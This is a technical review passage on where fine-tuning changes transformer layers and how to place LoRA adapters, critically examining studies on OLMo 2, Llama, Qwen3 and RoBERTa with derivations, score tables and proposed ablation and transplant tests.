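A small test on reasoning is similarly inconclusive. Freezing the lowest-ranked quarter of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised its score on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 13.33% to 16.67%, or one extra problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the score rose from 77% to 79%. The rankings also mix depth with matrix type, so the overlap between them doesn't favour either the middle or the late layers.

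### Training one layer at a time

The best evidence that many layers can be sufficient comes from training each layer separately. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) did this for all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, using an optimiser called MeZO that doesn't backpropagate the error. MeZO moves the weights slightly in a random direction z, then in the opposite direction, and estimates the gradient from the two losses:

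g ≈ z · [L(W + εz) − L(W − εz)] / 2ε.

Layer 6, at a relative depth of about 0.17, gave the best result on COPA, a task about causes and effects, and on DROP, which requires reasoning over a passage. On WSC, where the model works out what a pronoun refers to, layers 6, 10, 11, 21, 26, 28 and 29 all scored 72.12. These seven layers span relative depths from about 0.17 to 0.81, so finding that one of them is enough wouldn't show where in the model the skill is located.

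An exact tie among seven layers may partly reflect a small test set. *Dominant-Layer ZO* also reports that the choice of layer mattered much less with ordinary gradient training than with MeZO, so layer 6's advantage may have more to do with the optimiser than with which layers can learn these tasks.

### Where OLMo 2 and Mistral-7B change

Zhao and colleagues measured how much layers changed during fine-tuning and also trained some layers while freezing the rest. They studied Mistral-7B and four sizes of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters.

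Zhao and colleagues first compared base models with published fine-tuned versions, representing each text by one averaged activation vector. In the 64-layer OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the output. The distance between the two models' average activations was below 1 in most layers but exceeded 12 in the last five.

The second measure exaggerates the late change because activations grow sharply in roughly the last fifth of both the base and fine-tuned models, and Zhao and colleagues don't divide the distance by the size of the activations. CKA is biased upward in small samples, so with at most 1,000 texts for vectors of 5,120 entries, a value of 0.94 may understate the change.

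It is also unclear how much of the change in the late layers comes from SFT. Zhao and colleagues chose OLMo 2 because they wanted models trained with SFT alone, and they list its Instruct models as SFT-only. But Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) explain in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that the Instruct models also went through preference tuning and RLVR. Ai2 publishes the SFT-only versions separately. The CKA results isolate the effect of SFT only if Zhao and colleagues used those versions.

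Zhao and colleagues ran their own fine-tuning to measure weight change. In OLMo2-13B, the norm of the change rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to just over 0.10 in the last, with most of the increase after the midpoint. Each layer's four attention matrices have about 105 million entries in total, so a norm of 0.10 corresponds to a typical change of 0.00001 per weight. OLMo 2's weights start pretraining with a standard deviation of 0.02. If they are still about that size after pretraining, fine-tuning changed the last layer by roughly 0.05% and the early layers by half as much.

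Across the layers of OLMo2-13B, weight change had a correlation of −0.79 with the cosine similarity between the two models' activations. But weight change rises with depth and similarity falls, so they would correlate even if most of the difference in activations came from earlier layers.

When Zhao and colleagues predicted the next token from intermediate activations, accuracy also rose in the late layers, which fits both the middle-layer and the late-layer view. In OLMo2-32B, accuracy was below 0.05 in the first 50 layers, rose above 0.60 on MMLU within the last 14, then fell to 0.52 at the final layer.

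### Swapping layers between models

Zhao and colleagues also replaced a fifth of the layers in one model with the corresponding layers from the other. In one series of swaps with OLMo2-13B, replacing the first fifth lowered the MMLU score by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. The researchers suggest that late layers depend more on their neighbours, and that the knowledge gained in SFT may be mainly in the middle layers.

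These differences are too small to support that. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a difference of 0.003 is roughly 42 answers, and the standard error of a single score is about 0.004. Both versions answer the same questions, so counting the answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong would be a more precise test. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is small, but note that the trend is similar for other datasets and models.

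MMLU is also a poor choice for locating a new skill. Post-training hardly changes the score, so there is almost no gain that a swap could trace to particular layers. Walsh and colleagues report 67.5% for the base OLMo2-13B and 68.5% for the Instruct model, under different test conditions.

### Training one fifth of OLMo 2

The restricted runs are the most important evidence for the middle layers. Zhao and colleagues divided each OLMo 2 model into five equal segments and trained LoRA adapters in some of them. A code such as 01100 shows which segments had adapters. These are the GSM8K scores they quote:

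| Model | All layers | Best segments quoted | Poor segment quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.19 | – | 0.135 (00001) |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.28 | 0.375 (01000) | – |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.27 | 0.30 (01110) | 0.22 (10000) |
| OLMo2-32B | 0.29 | 0.32 (01100) | 0.25 (10000) |

Their label for 01000, "upper-middle", doesn't fit their notation. They call 10000 the bottom segment and 00001 the top one, and elsewhere they number the segments from input to output. In that order, 01000 is the second of five segments, at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4. This is still a middle segment by this report's definition, but it lies well before the depth of 0.6 where Harada and colleagues found weight change most predictive of accuracy gains. It is closer to the change-point layers that Liu and colleagues found in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

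The comparison with training all layers may not be fair, either. Zhao and colleagues used adapter ranks of 8 and 64 and say they kept the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. But one segment at rank 64 has 60% more trainable parameters than all five segments at rank 8, and if the ranks are equal, one segment has 80% fewer than all five. A single segment would need rank 40 to match all five at rank 8. They also say their best OLMo2-32B run used fewer parameters than the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the number nearly constant.

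The paper gives no learning rates, training lengths, seeds or error bars for these runs. It repeats the comparison of activations with different random seeds, but that doesn't show how much GSM8K scores vary between training runs. If the learning rate suited training a single segment but was too high for training all layers, training the segment could score higher for that reason alone.

The scores may come from a sample of 200 problems, since every quoted score is a multiple of 0.005, although rounding could produce the same pattern. With 200 problems, the OLMo2-7B scores would be 75 and 56 correct answers, a difference of about two standard errors. The advantage of 0.03 in the two larger models would be six problems, which could easily be due to chance. With all 1,319 test problems, the OLMo2-7B difference would be about five standard errors, but the other two would still be below two.

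Choosing the best result also inflates the apparent advantage. There are 31 ways to place adapters in at least one of five segments, and a different combination won in each of the three larger models. The middle segments do better in all three, which is some evidence for a pattern, but the evidence would be more convincing if Zhao and colleagues had chosen the segments on one set of problems and compared them with the baseline on another. They also claim in the abstract a gain of up to 10.2% for OLMo2-7B, but the quoted scores differ by 9.5 percentage points, or 34% in relative terms.

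Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements for testing whether a model can detect hate speech. They divided the 40 layers of OLMo2-13B into ten segments of four and trained one segment at a time.

| Segment, from the input | Relative depth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–0.1 | 0.4503 |
| 2 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.4589 |
| 3 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.4693 |
| 4 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.4761 |
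| 5 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.4771 |
| 6 | 0.5–0.6 | 0.4754 |
| 7 | 0.6–0.7 | 0.4502 |
| 8 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.4215 |
| 9 | 0.8–0.9 | 0.3966 |
| 10 | 0.9–1 | 0.3821 |

This is a cleaner comparison because the segments are all the same size. Accuracy changes smoothly with depth, which would be unlikely if the differences were mostly noise, and is lowest when the adapters are in the last four layers. With only three segments, adapters in the middle one also gave the highest accuracy, at 0.4721, compared with 0.4650 for the first and 0.4550 for the last.

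In Zhao and colleagues' table, the accuracy plateau runs only from a depth of about 0.2 to 0.6, although they conclude that it extends to 0.8. Accuracy at a depth of 0.7 to 0.8 is lower than in the first segment.

The low scores are a more serious problem. If the model only had to label each statement as hateful or harmless, random guessing would score about 0.5, and all ten segments scored below that. The differences between them might then show how strongly training biased the model towards one label. The untuned model's score and a count of each type of error would show whether that happened.

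### A skill learned or less damage

The GSM8K scores have a similar problem. Walsh and colleagues report the following accuracies for the untuned models.

| Model | Untuned, reported by Ai2 | LoRA in all layers | Best segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 67.5% | 28% | 37.5% |
| OLMo2-13B | 75.1% | 27% | 30% |
| OLMo2-32B | 78.8% | 29% | 32% |

A later Ai2 report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives 67.1% for the untuned 7-billion-parameter model, so its score doesn't rest on a single evaluation. The last stage of the base models' pretraining also included the GSM8K training problems and billions of tokens of synthetic mathematics.

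If the two sets of scores were comparable, fine-tuning would have destroyed more than half of OLMo2-7B's ability to solve these problems. Training only the second fifth of the layers would have preserved more of that ability than training every layer, and the scores would not be evidence that the model had learned to reason in those layers.

But the conditions probably differed. Ai2 puts worked examples in the prompt, which show a base model how to lay out its solution. Zhao and colleagues don't report the untuned model's score under their own conditions. If they gave no examples and used a strict answer checker, the untuned model might have scored only 10%, and fine-tuning would have improved it. Even then, much of the improvement could have come from learning the expected format, since the model could already solve most of the problems when given examples.

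Zhao and colleagues' scores hardly vary with model size, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability was holding them down. Their all-layer scores stay between 27% and 29%, while Ai2's figures rise by 11 points from the smallest of these models to the largest. The checker could have often rejected the format of the answers, or a length limit could have cut them off. Fine-tuning could also have damaged the larger models more than the smaller ones.

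Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence on damage by measuring the perplexity of OLMo2-13B on two other datasets. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it rises when the model assigns the text lower probability.

| Segments trained | IFEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.53 | 13.58 |
| All (11111) | 14.70 | 13.76 |
| First fifth (10000) | 14.61 | 13.63 |
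| Last fifth (00001) | 14.65 | 13.72 |
| Two middle fifths (00110) | 14.54 | 13.60 |

Training the middle layers changed perplexity least, which fits the idea that updates are safer there. But even training all layers raised perplexity by only about 1%, so the model doesn't seem to have lost most of its abilities. Perplexity on instructions and conversation prompts could miss damage specific to mathematics, though. The middle-layer setting here was also 00110, whereas 01110 was best on GSM8K.

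A run that learned nothing would leave perplexity unchanged, so low damage alone doesn't show success. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) therefore evaluates layer selection by both how well the model adapts to the new task and how well it keeps its other capabilities. Zhao and colleagues' experiment is missing the untuned model's score without worked examples and the fine-tuned models' scores with them. If the fine-tuned models returned to about 67% with examples in the prompt, fine-tuning would have left their arithmetic ability intact, whereas scores still near 30% would mean it had damaged that ability.

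### Why the layers that change most may not be the best to train

Weight change depends on what reduces the training loss, which isn't always what raises the test score. Suppose each worked solution has 100 tokens, of which 90 are wording and 10 are numbers. SFT counts every token equally, so most of the loss may come from the wording at first. The late layers can reduce that loss by making the expected words more likely, and if many examples require similar corrections, AdamW changes those layers in large, steady steps. But the test score depends only on the final number, which may depend on an intermediate result that the model has to compute several layers earlier. A small update that improves this computation could then raise accuracy more than the large update to the late layers.

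Activations in the late layers can also change when those layers are frozen, because the residual stream carries changes forward from earlier layers. CKA could therefore be lowest at the output even when fine-tuning updates only the middle layers.

Neither point explains why training only the middle layers would beat training all of them, since full training could in principle leave the other layers unchanged and find the same solution. The late layers may fit the wording of the training answers so quickly that little error remains for the middle layers to correct. Updates to the late layers also affect the model's output on every other task. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that late updates overwrite existing features, while the middle layers combine new information with old.

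One could test this by fine-tuning all layers of OLMo2-7B and then restoring the pretrained weights in the last fifth. If accuracy rose from 28% towards 37.5%, the late updates were harmful. If it fell, either they were useful or the earlier layers had adapted to them. The perplexity results only partly support the overwriting account, because training the first fifth also did more damage than training the middle.

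The layers that change most can sometimes be a good choice, though. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) fine-tunes a model once, ranks its layers by how much their weights changed, and then adds new trainable parameters only to the top-ranked layers. Expanding 9 or 10 layers matched expanding all of them and cut the trainable parameters from about 60% of the full model's size to about 30%. On MathQA, the more complex of the tasks, performance depended more on the number of expanded layers. This result conflicts with a simple rule of avoiding the most-changed layers, but showing that the ranking itself helped would require a comparison with expanding 9 or 10 of the least-changed layers.

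## Where to place LoRA adapters

Several groups have proposed rules for choosing which layers or matrices should get LoRA adapters. The rules conflict, and they rarely do much better than simple choices such as the middle layers, or every layer at a lower rank. In *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) even got a higher average score from a single adapter near the input of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than from adapters in all 32 layers, but mainly because the single adapter did less damage to what the model could already do.

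### What a placement experiment varies

An experimenter chooses which layers get adapters, which matrices within each layer get them, and the adapters' rank. An adapter of rank r on a matrix with d rows and k columns has r × (d + k) trainable parameters. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and three feed-forward matrices.

| Matrices | Dimensions of each | Parameters per unit of rank, each |
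|---|---|---|
| Query, output | 4,096 and 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Key, value | 1,024 and 4,096 | 5,120 |
| Gate, up-projection, down-projection | 14,336 and 4,096 | 18,432 |

Adapting all seven matrices in one layer therefore takes 81,920 parameters per unit of rank. Rank 8 in all 32 layers comes to 8 × 32 × 81,920 = 20,971,520 parameters, the same number as rank 32 in eight layers. If the experimenter used eight layers but kept the rank at 8, the total would fall to 5,242,880. A lower score could then mean that those were the wrong layers, or just that the adapters were too small.

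Placements with the same number of trainable parameters differ in what they can learn. Rank 8 everywhere can change every matrix's output in up to eight directions, which suits a task that needs small adjustments at many depths. Rank 32 in eight layers suits a task that needs a more complicated change in a few places. Rank can also affect the size of the updates, because LoRA usually multiplies BA by α/r, where α is a constant. If α stays at 16, raising the rank from 8 to 32 lowers the multiplier from 2 to 0.5, so a fair comparison requires raising α too or retuning the learning rate.

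Comparisons between matrix types have a similar problem because adapters of equal rank can differ in size. In Llama-3.1-8B, adapters on the three feed-forward matrices have 2.1 times as many parameters as those of the same rank on the four attention matrices. Hu and colleagues suggested adapting the attention matrices, but later researchers sometimes got better results from the feed-forward ones.

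In *PLoP*, Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2025) propose choosing which types of matrix to adapt by comparing the length of each type's output on text from the task with its length on random input of the same size. A high ratio suggests that training has already aligned the matrix with that kind of text, so they put adapters on the types with the lowest ratios. They choose the same types in every layer, so the method doesn't favour any depth.

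### Choosing layers by CKA

Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, look for the layers whose output differs most from their input before any fine-tuning. They run examples from the task through the model and record one token's vector after each layer, using the last token in text generators and the special first token in encoders. If Rₗ is the set of vectors after layer l, the layer's score is

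Iₗ = 1 − CKA(Rₗ₋₁, Rₗ),

and the layers with the highest scores get adapters. The rule resembles the one Liu and colleagues used to find change-point layers in chat models.

On GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MNLI and RTE, Ogawa and colleagues chose six of the 12 layers in the smaller RoBERTa. They excluded the first layer because an encoder's special token starts with the same vector in every text, which automatically gives that layer a nearly maximal score. Their selection averaged 84.7. Using the six middle layers scored only 0.2 points lower, every second layer 0.4 lower, the last six 1.3 lower, a mixture of the first and last layers 1.5 lower, and the first six 2.5 lower.

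They then compared their rule with the middle layers in three models of about 7 billion parameters, adapting half of the layers at rank 128. These are the GSM8K scores with ordinary LoRA:

| Model | All layers | Half, chosen by CKA | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | 42.85 | 47.28 | 45.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.50 | 72.76 | 71.95 |
| Gemma-7B | 75.11 | 74.58 | 76.72 |

They also tested competition mathematics and two sets of programming problems, and repeated everything with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the largest components of each weight matrix. The CKA rule scored higher than the middle layers in 13 of the 24 comparisons and lower in the other 11. Its average advantage was about half a point, and more than half of that came from one programming test, where Mistral-7B scored 48.20 with the CKA rule and 40.63 with the middle layers. Ogawa and colleagues argue that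 their rule avoids such failures by adapting to the model and task. One large gap among 24 comparisons isn't much evidence for that, especially when the lower score had a standard deviation of 2.89 over three runs.

The comparison with adapting all layers is less reliable because the all-layer scores come from earlier papers, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. For example, RoBERTa's accuracy on RTE rose from 74.5% with six adapted layers to 77.6% with nine, but the earlier figure for all 12 is 86.6%. Adapting three more layers probably doesn't account for all of that increase.

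Ogawa and colleagues also tested whether their chosen layers needed larger adapters. Doubling the rank from 8 to 16, with α raised in proportion, gave the six layers as many parameters as rank 8 in all 12. The average rose only from 84.70 to 84.79. Changing the number of layers had more effect. The average was 78.7 with one layer, 83.7 with three, 84.7 with six and 85.0 with nine. Three well-spaced or well-chosen layers may therefore provide most of the gain on these tasks, but the researchers didn't test random sets of three.

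Adapting only some layers can speed up training even if it doesn't improve the scores. Backpropagation can stop at the lowest layer that has an adapter, so training RoBERTa was almost 1.4 times faster when the early layers had no adapters, but only about 1.1 times faster when the selection included early layers. Speed is therefore a reason to prefer late adapters, regardless of where the model learns the task.

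### Gradients, weight density and random choices

Other rules use gradients. A large gradient on an adapter means that a small change there would reduce the error quickly. But the gradient also grows with the adapter's input: if a layer's input vectors were twice as long and nothing else changed, the gradient would double too. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, therefore divide the gradient by the typical length of the input:

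Resₗ = (average ‖∇ₗL‖) / √(average ‖φₗ‖²),

where ∇ₗL is the gradient for the adapter in layer l and φₗ is the input it receives. They call this the residual norm. "Residual" here means the error that an adapter could correct, not the residual stream. For squared error and linear adapters, they prove that a more exact version of the ratio measures how much of the error the layer could correct.

A high norm doesn't guarantee that training will make the correction. Xu and colleagues found that early layers often had larger norms but were harder to train, because their inputs varied too little in some directions. They also argue that layers whose updates interact weakly can correct more error together, which favours spreading adapters across the model's depth. The rule ranks layers by signal, so a layer in the middle of the ranking may not be in the middle of the model.

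In Qwen3-8B, placing adapters in five layers instead of every layer made training 55% to 75% faster but lowered performance by 9% to 17%. If the rank stayed the same, the five layers had only about a seventh as many adapter parameters, which could explain some of the drop in performance. Training the same five layers at a higher rank would show how much.

Any rule for choosing which matrices get adapters should be compared with random choice. *AQLoRA* (Islam, 2026) tested a rule based on weight density, the share of a matrix's weights that are smaller than 0.01 in absolute value, and found that it did no better than choosing a random subset. With adapters on 70% of the matrices in phi-1.5, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy on common-sense questions was 0.7 points lower than with adapters everywhere.

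Islam therefore dropped the rule and offers a choice of adapters in every layer for accuracy or only in the upper layers for speed. On six models with 1.4 to 14 billion parameters, the faster option lost 0.1 to 1.5 points. It left out only about the lowest 15% of the model, so the small losses don't show that the late layers alone would be enough.

### Do the layers that change most make the best places?

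Billa tested the rule that follows most directly from the depth profiles. One set of runs put adapters in the layers whose activations had changed most under CKA, another used the same number of random layers, and a third used all layers. The rank was higher when fewer layers had adapters, so each run had about the same number of trainable parameters. Billa trained BERT-base and Mamba for 2,000 steps on three objectives each, with two random seeds. Lower losses are better:

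| Model and objective | High-change layers | Random layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, masked words | 2.440 | 2.305 | 2.257 |
| BERT, sentence order | 0.694 | 0.690 | 0.689 |
| BERT, SimCSE | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Mamba, next token | 1.178 | 1.180 | 1.148 |
| Mamba, SimCSE | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Mamba, Barlow Twins | 96.55 | 97.73 | 94.39 |

Putting adapters in all layers gave the lowest loss on every objective, apart from a tie on SimCSE in BERT. In BERT, adapting the layers that change most worked worse than adapting random layers on masked-word prediction, even though that objective clearly changes the late layers most. In Mamba, adapting the layers that change most worked slightly better than adapting random ones on all three objectives. Billa suggests that targeted placement helps most when the change is sharply concentrated, as it is in Mamba.

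The sentence-order results provide almost no evidence about where to place adapters. A model that gives both answers a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and all three runs ended within 0.004 of that. Training the adapters removed the bias of BERT's output head, which had produced a starting loss of 3.2, but the model learned hardly anything about sentence order.

Billa also fine-tuned the models without adapters, unfreezing one group of layers at a time from the output end. BERT needed the top six of its 12 layers to come within 5% of the full fine-tuning loss on masked words, and on SimCSE both models needed every layer. Training only the last few layers may therefore not be enough, even when the profile peaks at the output.

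### Deriving a gradient score for each adapter

Zhang and colleagues use only one adapter, rather than choosing half of the layers. Their method, DomLoRA, scores each possible adapter by how strong a gradient it would receive at the start of training, then uses the one at the down-projection with the highest score.

Let G be the gradient of the loss for a complete weight matrix W, and let s = α/r. Since the adapted matrix is W + sBA, the chain rule gives

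gradient for B = sGAᵀ, and
gradient for A = sBᵀG.

Since B starts at zero, the gradient for A is also zero and only B can learn from the first step. The entries of A are random numbers between −1/√k and 1/√k, where k is the number of columns in W. Each entry has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/(3k). For r rows of such numbers, the average of AᵀA is r/(3k) times the identity matrix, so the average of ‖GAᵀ‖² is r/(3k) × ‖G‖². Averaging over example texts as well gives the score, which they call projected adapter gradient energy (PAGE):

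PAGE = (s²r / 3k) × average ‖G‖².

If every adapter has the same rank and α, only the gradient and the width k affect the ranking. A down-projection in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 columns, compared with 4,096 for the other matrices. It therefore needs 3.5 times as much gradient energy to get the same score.

One down-projection still scored highest in each model. It was in layer 6 of Qwen3-8B and layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues count layers from zero, so these are the seventh of 36 layers and the second of 32, at relative depths of 0.19 and 0.06. On one instruction dataset, the Qwen matrix accounted for 15% to 18% of the total score across all 252 matrices. *Dominant-Layer ZO* also singled out layer 6 of Qwen3-8B, using a different training method.

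The same matrix scored highest for general instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming, and it stayed highest throughout training. This consistency makes the score useful for engineering, since a probe of 32 examples takes about two minutes. But it is also evidence against treating the highest-scoring matrix as the location of a skill. The ranking probably reflects how pretraining arranged the model more than what each task requires.

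### DomLoRA compared with the untuned model

Zhang and colleagues first trained on 100,000 examples from a general instruction dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DomLoRA averaged 61.8 on six benchmarks, against 58.2 for ordinary LoRA, while using 0.7% as many trainable parameters. DomLoRA did better with each of three random seeds. The results look different next to the scores of the untuned model:

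| Benchmark | Untuned | LoRA in all layers | DomLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.2 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| TyDiQA (finding answers in a passage) | 48.5 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 50.4 | 41.2 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K | 85.3 | 77.9 | 84.9 |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 41.9 | 38.2 | 41.2 |
| Average | 61.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 |

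Ordinary LoRA made the model worse on average, and DomLoRA barely changed it. DomLoRA's gain of 0.8 over the untuned model is no larger than the standard deviation across its three runs. The gain also comes entirely from TruthfulQA. Without that benchmark, the untuned model averages 63.1 and DomLoRA averages 63.0. On TyDiQA, where training helped most, adapters in all layers gained three times as much as the single adapter.

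This is unsurprising, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions. Qwen3-8B was probably a post-trained version too, since it solved 93.8% of GSM8K before this training. Qwen3-8B's average score was 67.7 untuned, 67.4 with LoRA and 68.6 with DomLoRA. DomLoRA's single adapter improved some scores, including MMLU, from 67.2 to 71.9. Ordinary LoRA reached 71.1, so most of that improvement didn't depend on the placement.

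Separate runs on mathematics and programming are better tests of learning. Training Llama on mathematics raised its MATH-500 score from 43.2 to 48.4 with LoRA and to 48.2 with DomLoRA. Training it on programs raised its HumanEval score from 56.7 to 65.9 with either method, a gain of about 15 of the 164 programming problems. DomLoRA's one early adapter could evidently teach the model about as much as LoRA's adapters in every layer.

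DomLoRA's higher average across the mathematics, programming and conversation tests came mainly from GSM8K and a conversation benchmark, where ordinary LoRA fell below the untuned model and DomLoRA stayed slightly above it. Even the gains on MATH-500 and HumanEval may not reflect new skills. The prompts included instructions to put the final answer in a box or to write only a Python function, and training could have made the model follow them more reliably. These comparisons also use only one run of each method.

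### Was the comparison fair to ordinary LoRA?

Both methods used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is low for LoRA. Islam used 0.0003, 15 times as high. Zhang and colleagues tried three rates for DomLoRA, found that 0.00002 worked best, and didn't report a similar search for ordinary LoRA. A higher rate might have narrowed the gap by letting ordinary LoRA learn more from the data, and a lower one might have narrowed it by harming its mathematical ability less.

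The same search shows that DomLoRA can also damage a model if the adapter changes it too much, even when the adapter is at the chosen matrix. Raising the learning rate tenfold lowered DomLoRA's average score on eight benchmarks from 62.8 to 56.4, below the untuned model's 60.1.

Putting adapters in every layer doesn't have to hurt general performance, either. With adapters throughout Llama, NoRM, a variant of LoRA that removes noise from the updates, averaged 62.4 on general benchmarks, above DomLoRA's 61.8. Restricting NoRM to the one chosen matrix also gave 62.4. On Qwen3-8B, NoRM scored 69.5 with adapters throughout and 69.3 with one. The advantage of a single adapter therefore depends partly on how the adapters are trained.

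Zhang and colleagues tested their choice of matrix by putting a single adapter in four other places in Llama. The averages below cover seven benchmarks. The untuned average of 60.0 comes from scores they report elsewhere in the paper.

| Where the adapters were | PAGE, relative to the highest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Down-projection, layer 1 | 1.00 | 63.0 |
| Value matrix, layer 0 | 0.58 | 61.0 |
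| Value matrix, layer 1 | 0.52 | 59.6 |
| Value matrix, layer 9 | 0.11 | 57.4 |
| Attention output matrix, layer 11 | 0.11 | 55.8 |
| All attention matrices | – | 60.2 |
| All feed-forward matrices | – | 60.1 |
| None (untuned) | – | 60.0 |

The DomLoRA paper concludes that the method's gain comes from where the adapter is placed. The results show that even one small adapter can do harm, since the one in layer 11 lowered MMLU from 64.2 to 58.4. But they can't separate the PAGE score from depth or matrix type, because the best-performing adapter was the only one on a down-projection and the two lowest scores came from the two deepest layers.

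The best-performing adapter, which was on a down-projection, also had 3.6 times as many parameters as a value-matrix adapter of the same rank. Nobody tested another down-projection or any single matrix beyond layer 11, so the comparison omits the upper 20 of Llama's 32 layers. A down-projection in layer 16 or 24 might have worked just as well. Testing an adapter on each of the 32 down-projections, at the same rank and with the learning rate tuned separately for each, would settle the question but take 32 times as many runs as testing one.

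### What produces the early peak

Zhang and colleagues attribute the high scores to a very large entry in the input to the chosen down-projections and a strong error signal at their output. A single entry carried 92% of the input energy (the sum of squared values) in Qwen3-8B's chosen matrix and 93% in Llama's. In Llama, the average squared gradient for the residual stream, which reflects the strength of the error signal, was 940 times larger at the first layer than at the last.

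Other matrices had only one of these advantages. In Qwen3-8B, the largest input entry of the last layer's down-projection carried 17 times as much energy as the one in layer 6, but the error signal was about 600 times weaker. The down-projection in layer 0 had the strongest error signal, but its largest input entry carried only 1/274 as much energy as layer 6's. Both got much lower scores than layer 6. Zhang and colleagues say they can't explain why pretraining put the combination at layer 6 in one model and layer 1 in the other.

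In both of these pretrained models, the error signal in the residual stream grew stronger towards the input. So if their late layers change most, it can't be because the signal weakens as it passes back through the model.

Xu and colleagues propose dividing the gradient by the typical length of the input, which would reduce the effect of the large input entry. That would shrink the peak at layer 6 and might rank another matrix first. Two reasonable gradient scores could therefore lead to different adapter placements in the same model, because one increases with the length of the input and the other corrects for it.

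The dominant entry may also affect what the adapter can learn. If entry j of the input x is much larger than the rest, then

BAx ≈ xⱼ × Baⱼ,

where aⱼ is column j of A. The adapter adds roughly the same vector each time, scaled by one number. If this input entry helps to produce the nearly constant massive activations that Sun and colleagues found, a DomLoRA adapter might work largely like an adjustable constant that later layers can respond to. That could change the style of an answer without adding much computation. This is speculative, but one could check it by measuring how much the adapter's output varies between tokens and texts.

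### Why many placements can work

Adapters in very different places can produce the same improvement because each layer passes its output on to the next. Suppose a number x goes through two layers. The first adds x, giving 2x, and the second adds twice its own input, giving 6x. If the task requires 12x, training can make the first layer add 3x instead, so that the second receives 4x and returns 12x. Or it can leave the first layer alone and make the second add five times its input. Since either change is enough, an adapter's success at one layer doesn't show that the new ability belongs there.

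The same holds for larger models if their layers are linear. Write the output as (I + M₂)(I + M₁)x, where M₁ and M₂ are the layers' weights and I is the identity matrix. If an adapter changes M₁ by Δ, then changing M₂ by

(I + M₂)Δ(I + M₁)⁻¹

has exactly the same effect on every input, provided the inverse exists. The second change has no higher rank than Δ, so a LoRA adapter of the same size could make it.

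Real transformers aren't linear, and their depth does limit what an adapter can do. After an adapter in the last layer, there is no later attention that can use its output to move information between tokens. An adapter in an early layer is followed by many attention layers, but they are frozen, so its output has to be something they can already use. Both problems are milder in the middle layers. This would explain why the middle half did well in RoBERTa, and why segment-wise LoRA on OLMo 2 favoured segments away from the ends. DomLoRA's result in the second layer of Llama shows that the limit on early layers isn't strict, at least for a model that already has most of the abilities it needs.

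When an early adapter succeeds, the frozen layers after it may be doing most of the computation, as layer 3 did in the invented addition model. An adapter's success at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the skill is located there. The evidence would be stronger if the untuned model couldn't do the task even with worked examples in its prompt, and if only adapters in a narrow range of layers could learn it, even when the other layers got equal budgets and separately tuned learning rates. A single accuracy score would still combine the skill with its presentation. A depth sweep can avoid this by scoring the reasoning steps separately from the answer format.

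## Testing which layers carry the new skill

Training one layer at a time shows where a model can learn a task, but the finished model may perform it mostly in other layers. To find those layers in the finished model, researchers remove layers, copy layers from one model into another, or corrupt the connections between components, then measure how much performance changes. In mathematics, removing the same few layers hurts performance most both before and after post-training. The clearest evidence about a newly taught skill comes from a reference-following task, in which a small adapter helps only if certain middle layers come after it.

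### Removing layers, moving them and corrupting connections

Setting layer l's weights to zero removes its contribution to the residual stream, so xₗ = xₗ₋₁. If accuracy then drops sharply, the model depended on something the layer added. The test can exaggerate a layer's role, because later layers receive input unlike any they received in training, and it can understate the role if another layer can do the same job. The test also doesn't separate what fine-tuning changed in the layer from what the layer could already do.

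A transplant copies layers between two models that started from the same pretrained weights. If one of them is the pretrained model itself, one can either insert a fine-tuned layer into it or revert a layer of the fine-tuned model to its pretrained weights. These two tests can disagree. Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy from 50% to 70% by changing layers 10 and 20, and the gain requires both changes. Inserting either layer alone then leaves accuracy at 50%, which suggests that neither layer matters, while reverting either one removes the whole gain, which suggests that both do.

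| How the two changes combine | Accuracy with only layer 10's change inserted | Accuracy with only layer 10's change reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 70% | 70% |
| Both are necessary | 50% | 50% |
| Each adds half of the gain | 60% | 60% |

If either change is enough, layer 10 appears to produce the whole gain when it is inserted but none of it when it is reverted. If both changes are necessary, layer 10 appears to produce none of the gain in the insertion test and all of it in the reversion test. A transplant can also fail because the receiving model's layers have adapted to different neighbours, as apparently happened in the encoder that received another model's early layers.

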